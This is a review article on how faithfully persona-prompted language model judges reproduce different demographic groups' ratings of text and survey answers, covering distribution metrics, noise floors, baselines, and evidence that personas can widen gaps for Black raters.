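# How faithfully language model judges represent the preferences of groups unlike them

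## What a model judge is asked to do when it speaks for a group

A model judge is a large language model that rates a piece of text, or chooses between two answers, in place of a person. AI developers use such judges to grade the output of other models and to label data in bulk. Many of these judgments have no correct answer. People disagree about whether a comment is offensive or an email is polite, and part of the disagreement is related to their age, gender, race, education or country. A developer who wants to know what Black Americans or older women think of a text can recruit some and ask them, but it is cheaper to tell a language model to answer as one of them. For several years, researchers have measured how well the model's answers match the group's, and their results depend a good deal on what they count as a match.

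A definition in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), an overview of automated evaluation, treats the judge as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the item to judge, $C$ is the context that comes with it (the instructions, the rating scale) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The verdict can be a score, a preference between two answers or a written critique.

Before language models could act as judges, developers had to choose between automatic metrics and human raters. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a translation or summary with a reference text. They run at any scale but match surface patterns and miss meaning. Human raters understand what they read, but they are slow and cost money. A model judge follows written instructions as a human rater would, but works much faster. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of the use of model judges, collects researchers' claims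 about their cost, including that GPT-4 costs less than workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers usually check a model judge by comparing its ratings with some human ones, then use the model alone if the agreement passes a threshold. This check can be no better than the human ratings it relies on, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* finds little agreement among researchers on how to collect them. The check also doesn't measure agreement separately for each group, so a judge can pass by agreeing well with raters as a whole while agreeing badly with a minority of them.

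The savings from using a model look largest where people are hard to find. According to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Pew draws home addresses at random, recruits by letter, and lets people answer by web or phone, all of which takes time and labour. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) point out in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that one round of a major US survey panel still contains only about thirty Black Republicans. A language model can produce a thousand imitation respondents for very little money, but nobody can easily check them when the group has so few real answers.

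### From survey simulation to the persona prompt

The idea of using a language model as a stand-in for a group comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model could serve as a proxy for particular human sub-populations. They thought the biases of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, varied from group to group much as people's views do, whereas other researchers had often treated a model's bias as uniform across everything it writes. If Argyle and colleagues were right, the right prompt would bring out a particular group's answers, a property they named "algorithmic fidelity". To test for it, they gave GPT-3 thousands of short backstories, each drawn from a real participant's answers in a large American survey, and had it respond as that participant. They called the results "silicon samples" and compared them with the human samples. They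 did not present the method as a way to simulate specific individuals.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method and vocabulary are still used. Some companies now sell "silicon sampling" as a substitute for polls. Pew Research Center has experimented with it but does not use it for published results. A synthetic respondent is a model that answers a survey as if it were a described person, while a digital twin is based on one real person's profile and earlier answers. A model judge that speaks for a group is similar to a synthetic respondent, except that it rates someone else's text instead of reporting an attitude of its own. Evidence from surveys is therefore relevant to model judges, but a model that predicts money worries well may not predict offence well.

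A persona prompt makes an ordinary judge a stand-in for a group by telling the model whose viewpoint to take. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, examined the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found that they differ in how they assign the role and how they convey the demographic facts. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), speak in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or set out an interview in which the respondent has already stated a gender and a race and the model continues in that voice. It can give the demographic facts in ordinary words, as labelled fields ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only by implication, through a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". These options combine into nine types of prompt. Across five open models, interviews and names produced less stereotyped portrayals, and survey answers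 closer to the real ones, than the alternatives did. A study that uses one wording therefore shows only how that wording performs.

In the notation above, the persona prompt only adds to $C$. The words "a Hispanic woman" contain no data on what Hispanic women think of the text being judged. They shift the model's answer according to what the model learned to associate with them in training, which may be the group's real opinions, other people's beliefs about the group, or a mixture. Researchers therefore also run the judge without a persona prompt, as an unconditioned judge, and compare the two to isolate the effect of the label.

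A judge normally gives one answer, but a group gives many, so researchers need a way to get a spread of answers from a model. They can read the probability the model assigns to each option before it writes anything, run the same prompt many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, uses probabilities for base models, which have had only their initial training on text. For instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests, it uses stated percentages because these were consistently closer to the human data. The methods can give different results for the same model, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating them as interchangeable.

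### Personalised and pluralistic alignment

Demand for such judges comes partly from a change in what developers want from AI systems. Developers usually align a model with human wishes by collecting many people's preferences between answers and training the model towards them. This fits the model to an average person and treats differences between people as noise. Personalised alignment instead fits the model to each user's preferences, while pluralistic alignment fits it to the values of many groups at once. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three things that pluralistic alignment could mean.

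In the **Overton** sense, a model's response should contain every reasonable answer to a question and no others. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

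In the **steerable** sense, a model keeps to a requested viewpoint, which may be defined by a philosophical school, a single value or a population. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$ that specifies the viewpoint, the model's answer must be consistent with $a$ or follow from it.

A model speaks for a stated population in the **distributional** sense when it gives each answer as often as that population does. If a fifth of the population would say no, the model should say no about a fifth of the time.

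Wu and Bodhwani compare the three using one invented question, whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton response presents the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. A steerable model told to give priority to people with limited mobility does so coherently. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three options, a distributional model reproduces those shares. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it could list every view but get their shares wrong, or match the shares on a multiple-choice question but be unable to explain any of the views.

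*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation under the steerable sense, with the user as the viewpoint. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, because accurately predicting one user's wishes does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but Wu and Bodhwani's reason is a good one, and it applies to model judges as much as to chatbots.

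A persona-prompted judge is itself a steered model, so a developer who uses one to grade how well a chatbot serves a group relies on the judge to have the same ability the chatbot is being graded on.

### Four targets

"The judge represents the group" can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

- *One person's answer*: what this particular woman would say about this comment.
- *A group's average*: the mean rating that women give it.
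- *A group's response distribution*: the share of women who choose each point on the scale.
- *The difference between two groups*: how far women's ratings lie from men's, and in which direction.

Someone who knew every individual's answer could work out each group's response distribution, its average, and the gap between groups. The distributions alone are enough to calculate the averages and the gap, but they don't show which member gave which answer. An average alone reveals neither the individual answers nor their spread. These inferences require perfect knowledge, which no judge has, and approximate success on one target guarantees little about the others.

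Suppose that 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to some question and 40 per cent no, and that a judge knows nothing about the members except that they belong to the group. Its best strategy for guessing individuals' answers is to say yes every time, which is right for 60 per cent of them but shows a divided group as unanimous. A judge that instead says yes at random 60 per cent of the time matches the group's distribution, but its guesses about individuals are right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own findings. The models reproduced several patterns in aggregate human ratings, which leaves open how well they would predict individual responses.

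The average is the easiest of the four. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Fallback to Frontline* that this explains some of the conflict in the literature, because simulating individuals implicitly requires the full spread of judgments within a group, while estimating a subgroup's mean requires one number. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a mean. The mean may be enough for ranking two drafts of a message, but a moderator couldn't learn from it that a comment most of a group finds harmless gravely offends one member in ten.

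Errors can also cancel out between groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. Option A is preferred by 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts an even split overall, so checking it only against the whole population would reveal no error.

The difference a judge predicts between groups needs its own check, even when the distribution it predicts for each group looks good. Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes in one country and 50 per cent in another. One judge predicts 55 per cent for both, and another predicts 65 and 45. Every prediction is off by five points, so the judges get the same accuracy score in each country, although the first predicts no gap and the second predicts a gap twice the real size. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi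 and colleagues (2026) call these failures flattening and caricature, and propose a separate measure because standard scores do not distinguish them. A judge can also predict the gap correctly while being wrong about both countries. If it predicted 80 and 70 per cent, the ten-point gap would be right, but each prediction would be 20 points too high.

### Measuring the distance between judge and group

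To compare a judge's distribution with a group's, researchers need a single number for how far apart the two are. The simplest is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

which is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 to 1. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an example from a US survey about worry over paying bills. The population splits 34, 40 and 26 per cent between "a lot", "a little" and "not at all", while people who earn $100,000 or more split 12, 43 and 45. The differences are 22, 3 and 19 points; half their sum is 22 points, so the distance is 0.22.

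Total variation ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group calls a comment "not offensive at all", a judge that answers one step up the scale and a judge that answers "very offensive" both score 1, the worst possible. For rating scales, then, researchers often prefer the earth mover's distance (EMD), which pictures each distribution as piles of earth along the scale and measures the work of reshaping one into the other: the amount moved times the number of steps. On a scale with $K$ points it equals the sum of the gaps between the two running totals. If $F_k$ is the share of the judge's distribution at point $k$ or below, and $G_k$ the same share for the group, then

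$$\mathrm{EMD} = |F_1 - G_1| + |F_2 - G_2| + \dots + |F_{K-1} - G_{K-1}|, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}}{K-1}.$$

The largest possible distance is $K-1$, when all the answers in one set are at one end of the scale and all the answers in the other are at the opposite end, so the similarity $s$ runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) use $s$ to test 23 open models as judges of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They include an example that shows why the choice of target matters. It is a Reddit comment containing one swear word, and its author hopes that certain laws fall and that male politicians stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment on a five-point scale from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). The judge is Llama 70B, an open model from Meta,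 and its rows show the probability the model assigned to each rating. The mean is calculated by scoring the ratings in equal steps from 0 for A to 1 for E.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Judge, no persona | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Judge as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
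| Judge as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A developer who looked only at averages would miss that men and women reacted differently to the comment. Both groups have the same mean rating, but the men all gave mild to middling ratings, while two of the women saw nothing offensive in it and one gave it the highest rating on the scale.

The unconditioned judge scores about 0.76 against the men. The running totals for the men, up to and including A, B, C and D, are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. For the judge they are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The gaps are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97, so $s = 1 - 0.97/4$, or about 0.76. The same calculation against the women gives 0.64, so without a persona the judge is closer to the men than to the women on this comment. The persona prompt raises the match with the men to 0.91, but the match with the women only to 0.67.

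Occhipinti and colleagues use $\Delta s$ for the change in the distribution score $s$ that a persona brings. Here it is about +0.15 for men and +0.04 for women, so the score improved for both. But the woman persona made the judge's mean for women less accurate: it was 0.24 too high without the persona and 0.33 too low with it. The personas also created a false gap between the sexes, with means 0.31 apart when the real means are identical. A paper could truthfully report any one of these three results.

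No single distance measure captures every important difference between a group's answers and a model's predictions. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model gives no weight to an answer that one person in ten chose.

### Noise floors and baselines

Four raters per group are only enough to illustrate a calculation. Of the 70 ways to split the eight ratings above into two groups of four, 22 put the groups at least as far apart, in total variation, as the real men and women are, so the difference between the men and women may well be due to chance.

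Human answers come from a sample that doesn't mirror the group exactly, so even a judge with perfect knowledge of the group would differ from the observed distribution by some margin. Researchers estimate this margin, called the noise floor, by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and measuring the distance between the halves' answers. Both halves come from the same group, so any difference is due to chance. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this for 15 rounds of a Pew panel and found average total variation distances of 0.079 for groups with one shared attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The floor rises because each added attribute leaves fewer people in the group. A judge with an error of 0.15 on three-attribute groups could therefore be nearly perfect, and a judge with larger errors on these groups than on broad ones may not be any worse at representing them.

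The split-half distance is a cautious floor. Under simple random sampling, it is about twice the miss that a perfect judge would show against the full group, because each half has only half the people and both halves contain error. In the example, the split-half distance averages 0.33 for the four men and 0.67 for the four women, while the persona-prompted judge missed them by 0.26 and 0.48. Even with the floors halved, chance error is too large to tell a good judge from a bad one using this one comment.

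Occhipinti and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by averaging over some 268,000 pairs of text and group for each model. Each text has only about six ratings from all raters together, so a single pair is almost uninformative, but most of the chance variation cancels out in the average. One distortion remains, because a judge with spread-out predictions tends to score better against a group with spread-out ratings, whether or not its predictions reflect anything about that group. The researchers therefore repeat their comparisons with reference groups matched for the number of ratings, and again with a measure based only on whether the judge's most likely answer is also the group's.

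Besides a noise floor, which marks how well a judge could possibly do, a measure needs a baseline for how well a judge would do with no knowledge. This is especially true of $s$, because its scores look high. A judge that ignored the comment and put 20 per cent on each of the five ratings would score 0.78 against the men and 0.85 against the women, and the latter is far better than the 0.67 of the judge that read the comment and answered as a woman.

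Hu and colleagues build this kind of guess into their score,

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the even spread. A perfect match scores 100 and a guess of equal shares scores 0. By this formula the judge in the example gets 57 as a man and −20 as a woman. (The benchmark itself divides by the average distance over a whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.) Of the 45 models that they tested, mostly releases from 2024 and early 2025, ten scored below zero.

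Equal shares are a weak baseline, since beating them may show only that the judge interprets the question correctly. Using the overall average as the prediction for every group is a better test of whether the judge's predictions reflect anything specific to the group. In the example, pooling all eight ratings and using the result for both sexes scores 0.88 against each. The man persona narrowly beats that score, and the woman persona falls well short of it. The pooled figure has an unfair advantage here because each group supplied half of the ratings. This advantage shrinks when the group is a small part of a large population.

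On real surveys, the overall average is a hard estimate to beat, because groups differ less than people tend to expect. In the Pew data of Rennard and Xypolopoulos, the answers of men and of women differ from those of the whole population by an average of only 0.039 in total variation. The figure is 0.071 for political parties, 0.080 for racial groups and 0.088 for religious groups. When GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was told which single-attribute group to simulate, its average error was 0.212. Reporting the national result for every group would have been more than twice as close. The newer GPT-5.5 cut the error by 34 to 38 per cent on the two survey rounds where they compared the models, but it is probably still less accurate than the national average. Getting that average requires a survey of the population, but one survey of everyone costs much less than a separate one for each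 group. A judge that can't beat the average adds no useful information about the group.

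## Whose judgments the judge gives, with and without a named group

When a developer asks a model how offensive a comment is without naming a group, the rating still fits some people's views better than others'. If the judge favoured no group, its ratings would be about equally far from every group's. Researchers have measured these distances since 2023 and mostly found majority skew, meaning that the model's ratings are closer to those of majority or advantaged groups than to everyone else's.

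### Judges with no persona prompt

The first large measurements used opinion surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 American demographic groups. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They scored each model against each group with the similarity $s$ that Occhipinti and colleagues later applied to text. All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

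Training affected which groups the models matched best. Base models were closest to political moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models further trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.80 for agreement with people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 for those earning $100,000 or more, while the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.69 and 0.71. The order of the two income groups reversed, but the gap between them was small compared with the drop in agreement with both. The workers who had rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or over, an age group that every model represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm a link between the raters and the models' opinions, because OpenAI had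 not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made the same kind of comparison between countries. They asked one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys, a set they named GlobalOpinionQA. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. On a single question, its answers could differ greatly even from those of the best-matched countries. On a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, but 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose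 it.

All of these models are obsolete, and a survey asks about attitudes, whereas a judge reacts to a particular text. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness, then measured how far each rating was from those of three human raters. Both models' ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters, by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. On offensiveness, they were also further from older raters' ratings, by about 0.01 points per year of age, or roughly 0.4 points over 40 years. Gender made no significant difference. On politeness, the gap between people who had not finished high school and everyone else was larger, at 0.34 to 0.57 points, but only 76 ratings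 came from people who had not finished. Overall, demographics explained little of the distance between a model's ratings and any one rater's.

Occhipinti and colleagues studied the same question with newer open models and compared whole distributions. Their 23 judges come from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They include base and instruction-tuned versions of eleven models, and only the tuned version of a twelfth. The human data consist of 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people, who rated workplace emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. The emails and comments come from POPQUORN, the collection that Schäfer and colleagues used, so the two studies have different models but overlapping human raters.

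Without a persona, every base model and most of the tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap in $s$ between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned models. Multiplying by four converts these gaps to steps on the rating scale. To match Black raters as well as it matches White raters, a base judge would have to move an extra 36 per cent of its probability by one point, and a tuned judge about 19 per cent. With the three tasks pooled, every model was also closer to college-educated raters than to those with a high-school education. The researchers found no gender default, as the gap between men and women averaged less than 0.01. Age was the only attribute on which the models disagreed, with base models generally closest to the oldest raters and most tuned models closest to the youngest.

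Some of these leanings depend on the task. On politeness, all 12 tuned judges were closest to college-educated raters, but on offensiveness nine were closest to people with a high-school education or less. The White–Black gap for tuned judges also fell to 0.023 on offensiveness, and three were no closer to White raters than to Black raters.

Part of each gap comes from the number of people who rated each text, so the difference between 0.089 and 0.047 may not mean that instruction tuning halves the skew. Suppose that opinion in two groups is spread evenly over the five ratings, and that a judge predicts exactly this. If five people from one group each choose a different rating, the judge scores 1. If only one person from the other group rates the text, that rating is treated as the group's whole distribution, and the judge scores between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the rating. The judge is equally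 accurate about both groups, but it scores much lower for the second because the sample is smaller.

Many texts in the data have only one Black or Asian rater, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group. The gaps for base models shrank substantially, and a few changed sign. The gaps for tuned models also shrank, but the White–Black gap stayed positive in every model. The tuned models' race gaps also remained in a second check, which looks only at the most likely rating. The finding that tuned judges lean towards White raters is therefore well supported, but the two headline numbers are poor guides to how large that lean is and how tuning changed it.

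Some newer commercial models have a related weakness. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, using chatbot conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool. Three of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed when the raters were all Latinx, and only the much smaller Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. One failed group out of 13 is a narrow result, but it adds evidence on a group that Occhipinti and colleagues had to drop because they had too few Hispanic raters.

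Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that four small open models diverged consistently from raters in Sub-Saharan Africa when classifying harmful posts. The measure is indirect. It compares patterns in the models' uncertainty and characterises each model only by the posts where the model chose a label that no human rater had chosen.

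### Adding the group's name

Early survey studies tried to correct this kind of lean with persona prompts, which tell the judge whose view to take. Santurkar and colleagues steered their models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three ways of stating the group. The improvement was modest, even though they kept whichever of the three worked best for each question, a choice that requires already having the group's answers. Most models moved closer to most groups by a similar amount, so the same groups remained the worst represented.

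Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country made the model's answers most similar to that country's on average, but some individual answers were caricatures. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of Russians called it unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when asked to respond as someone from Russia. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent, although 42 per cent of Russians chose it. Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

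Studies of text ratings had mixed results. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, gave demographic profiles to 17 models on tasks such as detecting toxicity and hate speech. Accuracy rose by up to eight percentage points, and in the most extreme case a model changed over 80 per cent of its labels. But the effect varied widely with the model and the wording, and there was no text on which the profiles changed every model's label. For five of the seven datasets, the researchers had no information about the real raters and borrowed profiles from another dataset, so we can't tell from the changes on those five whether a model moved closer to the people described.

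A changed rating is weak evidence in any case. Schäfer and colleagues also ran a placebo condition, in which they told the models the rater's height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. These facts moved the ratings about as much as race, age and gender did, and sometimes more for offensiveness. But the placebo changes followed no pattern, while some of the demographic ones did. For example, Claude's politeness ratings moved further from its default the older the rater it had to imitate.

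The gains may be small partly because demographics predict little about how people rate text. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to estimate that the available facts about the raters explained 2.9 per cent of the variation in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and 1.4 per cent in its politeness ratings. The text itself explained about 29 and 44 per cent. In a 2012 American election survey, by contrast, facts about the respondents, including their attitudes and behaviour, explained 72 per cent of the variation in presidential vote.

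Hu and Collier found that persona prompts helped most on questions where the facts in the persona mattered most. On survey questions of this kind, a 70-billion-parameter model captured 81 per cent of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Groups can still differ where these facts explain little of the overall variation. If one small group rates differently, the difference adds little to a total calculated over everyone, even if it is large and matters to the people in that group.

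Occhipinti and colleagues calculated the conditioning effect, $\Delta s$, separately for each group to find out which groups a persona helps. The effect is negative when naming a group moves the judge away from that group's ratings. On average, the persona had little effect on the tuned models, helping five of the 12, hurting five and leaving two unchanged. It helped ten of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014.

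The average effect of personas on tuned judges is close to zero because gains for some groups cancel losses for others. Personas improved the match with White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They worsened it for women, Asian people, Black people, and people with graduate degrees. The loss was largest for Black raters, at −0.033 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.048 to −0.020). The unconditioned judges already matched White raters better than Black raters, and personas widened that gap.

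Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task, where the effect was −0.035 for both women and Asian raters, −0.074 for Black raters, and larger still for Black women. An effect of −0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the judge's probability one point further from where it should be. On intimacy, the only reliable loss was −0.018 for Black raters, and on politeness no minority group lost anything. An ordinary validation study could easily miss this pattern, because the average for tuned judges on offensiveness was only −0.011.

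The split between groups may also explain a result that seems to conflict with it. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested five open models on the same comments and emails and measured agreement with individual raters. Race was the only attribute that improved agreement on offensiveness, and only for two of the five models. Those scores pool raters of all races, and about three quarters of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings come from White people. A race label that improves agreement with White raters and reduces it with Black raters could therefore raise the overall score. The disagreement on politeness is harder to resolve. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that four of the five models did best with no persona, and that adding race lowered a small Llama model's agreement score from 0.35 to 0.25. The tuned judges of Occhipinti and colleagues barely changed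 on that task. Part of the reason may be that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used smaller models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

Rewording the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues reran all 23 judges with an interview-style prompt, the kind that had done well in the tests by Lutz and colleagues. For tuned models, the conditioning effect fell by a further 0.020 on average and became negative for all 16 groups, including White people and men. For base models, the effect hardly changed.

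### Where the persona moves the ratings

Comparing mean ratings rather than full distributions helps explain why a persona benefits some groups and harms others. Ratings run from 0 (not at all offensive or polite) to 1 (very). In the table, the "People" columns show how far each group's mean is from the mean of all raters. The other columns show how far the persona moved the mean rating of base and tuned judges. If a judge started at the overall mean and represented the group perfectly, its figure would equal the "People" figure.

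| | Offensiveness: people | Base judges | Tuned judges | Politeness: people | Base judges | Tuned judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.027 | +0.020 |
| Woman | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.029 | +0.009 |

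Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052, but telling the tuned judges to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080, about 50% more. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the judges' ratings still rose by 0.039 when they were told to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the persona activates an expectation that the named group takes offence more easily, whether or not it does.

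They also argue that the persona moves ratings in the same direction whatever the group. This describes politeness well, because every persona in the table raised the ratings of both base and tuned judges. Even the Asian persona raised them, although Asian raters found the emails less polite than average. The claim fits offensiveness less well. The tuned judges' ratings rose for Black people and women, but fell slightly for White people and barely changed for men. On that task the direction depends on the label, but the size of the change is a poor guide to how the group differs.

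The overshoot for Black raters is too small to explain the drop in score. A judge that started at the overall mean and rose by 0.080 would end only 0.028 above the average for Black raters, closer than where it began. Yet the score fell by 0.074, almost as much as the rating rose. The most likely explanation is that, before anyone named a group, the tuned judges already rated most comments at least as offensive as Black raters did. Nearly any increase would then move the judge further from Black raters' ratings, even when the group does give higher ratings than others.

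The starting point also explains why the results for offensiveness and politeness differ. Across judges and personas, the more a persona raised the offensiveness rating, the more agreement the judge lost (a correlation of −0.93). For politeness, larger increases went with gains in agreement (+0.75). The judges had underrated politeness without a persona, averaging 0.38 against a human mean of 0.58, so raising their ratings brought them closer to people in general. Only five of the 11 personas examined moved the politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A developer who saw agreement improve could conclude that the judge had taken on the group's perspective, when adding a constant to every rating might have improved agreement about as much.

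Base models benefit from personas for a similar reason. They also overrate offensiveness, and most personas lower their ratings towards the human ones. The spread of their predictions probably doesn't explain the gain, because the average gain rises from 0.014 to 0.032 when only the most likely rating counts. The gap between the base models' offensiveness ratings with Black and White personas was also about right, at 0.075 compared with a real gap of 0.070, but on politeness they reversed the order of the two groups.

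A base model is still not the better choice, because without a persona the tuned models scored 0.077 higher than the base ones, more than five times the average gain that a persona gave a base model. Occhipinti and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two errors. A judge can misread the text, which makes it wrong for every group, or it can miss how one group differs from the others. Instruction tuning reduces the first error but not the second.

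The same distinction explains why larger judges do not gain more from a persona. Among tuned models, larger ones agreed better with human raters (a correlation of 0.85 between $s$ and the logarithm of the number of parameters). But across all 23 judges, size had essentially no correlation with the conditioning effect (0.016). The biggest gains from a persona, just over 0.04, were in the base versions of Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

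Because 11 models appear in both versions, the comparison suggests that something in the training between the two causes the uneven effect. It can't identify what, because instruction tuning combines several stages and kinds of data, and the two versions also received the prompt in different formats. The results cover three tasks, all in English, and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they may not hold for other languages, other kinds of judgment or the largest commercial models. The ratings are also public, and any model that saw them in training would probably agree with the raters more closely than it would on new texts.

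### What the model has learned about the group

When a persona changes a model's ratings but they don't match the group's, the model may never have learned how the group differs, or it may have learned this but not use it when answering. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in Mistral-7B, an open model, using answers from Pew's surveys. The title names three properties. Information about a group is readable if a researcher can recover the group's opinions from the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and earlier work had already shown that this is possible. The information is faithful if groups that give similar survey answers also produce similar activity inside the model, and it is used if it affects the model's answers.

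To measure faithfulness, Robbani took 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as age and political party. For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani calculated the average earth mover's distance between their real answers to the same survey questions, and the distance between the internal activity that descriptions of the two groups produced in the model. If the model arranges the groups as the survey does, pairs that are far apart by one measure will be far apart by the other, and the rank correlation will be close to 1.

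Robbani calculated this correlation at 1,089 places in the network. Picking the highest of so many values would exaggerate the result, so the reported figures come from data not used to choose the place. The correlations reach about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion. Qwen models gave similar results, again with race and religion weakest.

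Much less of this information reached the answers. Let $P_B$ be the real answers of group B, and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ the model's predictions when the prompt names group A or group B. The benefit of naming the right group is then

$$\mathrm{EMD}(Q_A, P_B) - \mathrm{EMD}(Q_B, P_B).$$

The benefit averaged about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In an instruction-tuned version of the same model, the benefit was 3.9 per cent of the error. Robbani describes these figures as how far the predictions move when the identity changes, but the formula counts only movement towards the right group. A model whose answers moved a long way in unhelpful directions would also score close to zero. The finding is therefore compatible with the offensiveness results, where the persona changed the ratings substantially without improving the match.

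Robbani also overwrote the network's activity for one group's description with its activity for another's. This changed the model's answers most clearly for groups defined by race and political ideology, which the model arranges less faithfully than most. For the types of group it arranges best, no effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These experiments used only 12 pairs of groups per type and one 7-billion-parameter model, so there may have been effects too small to detect.

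If a model's internal activity contains good information that its answers don't reflect, a developer might want to extract it directly. Robbani trained a simple regression to predict a group's answers from the activity of a single component. Its predictions were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey than the model's own answers, but the average answer of the other groups to the same question was a more accurate prediction still. For groups defined by age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for the best prediction from its internal activity and 0.133 for the other groups' average.

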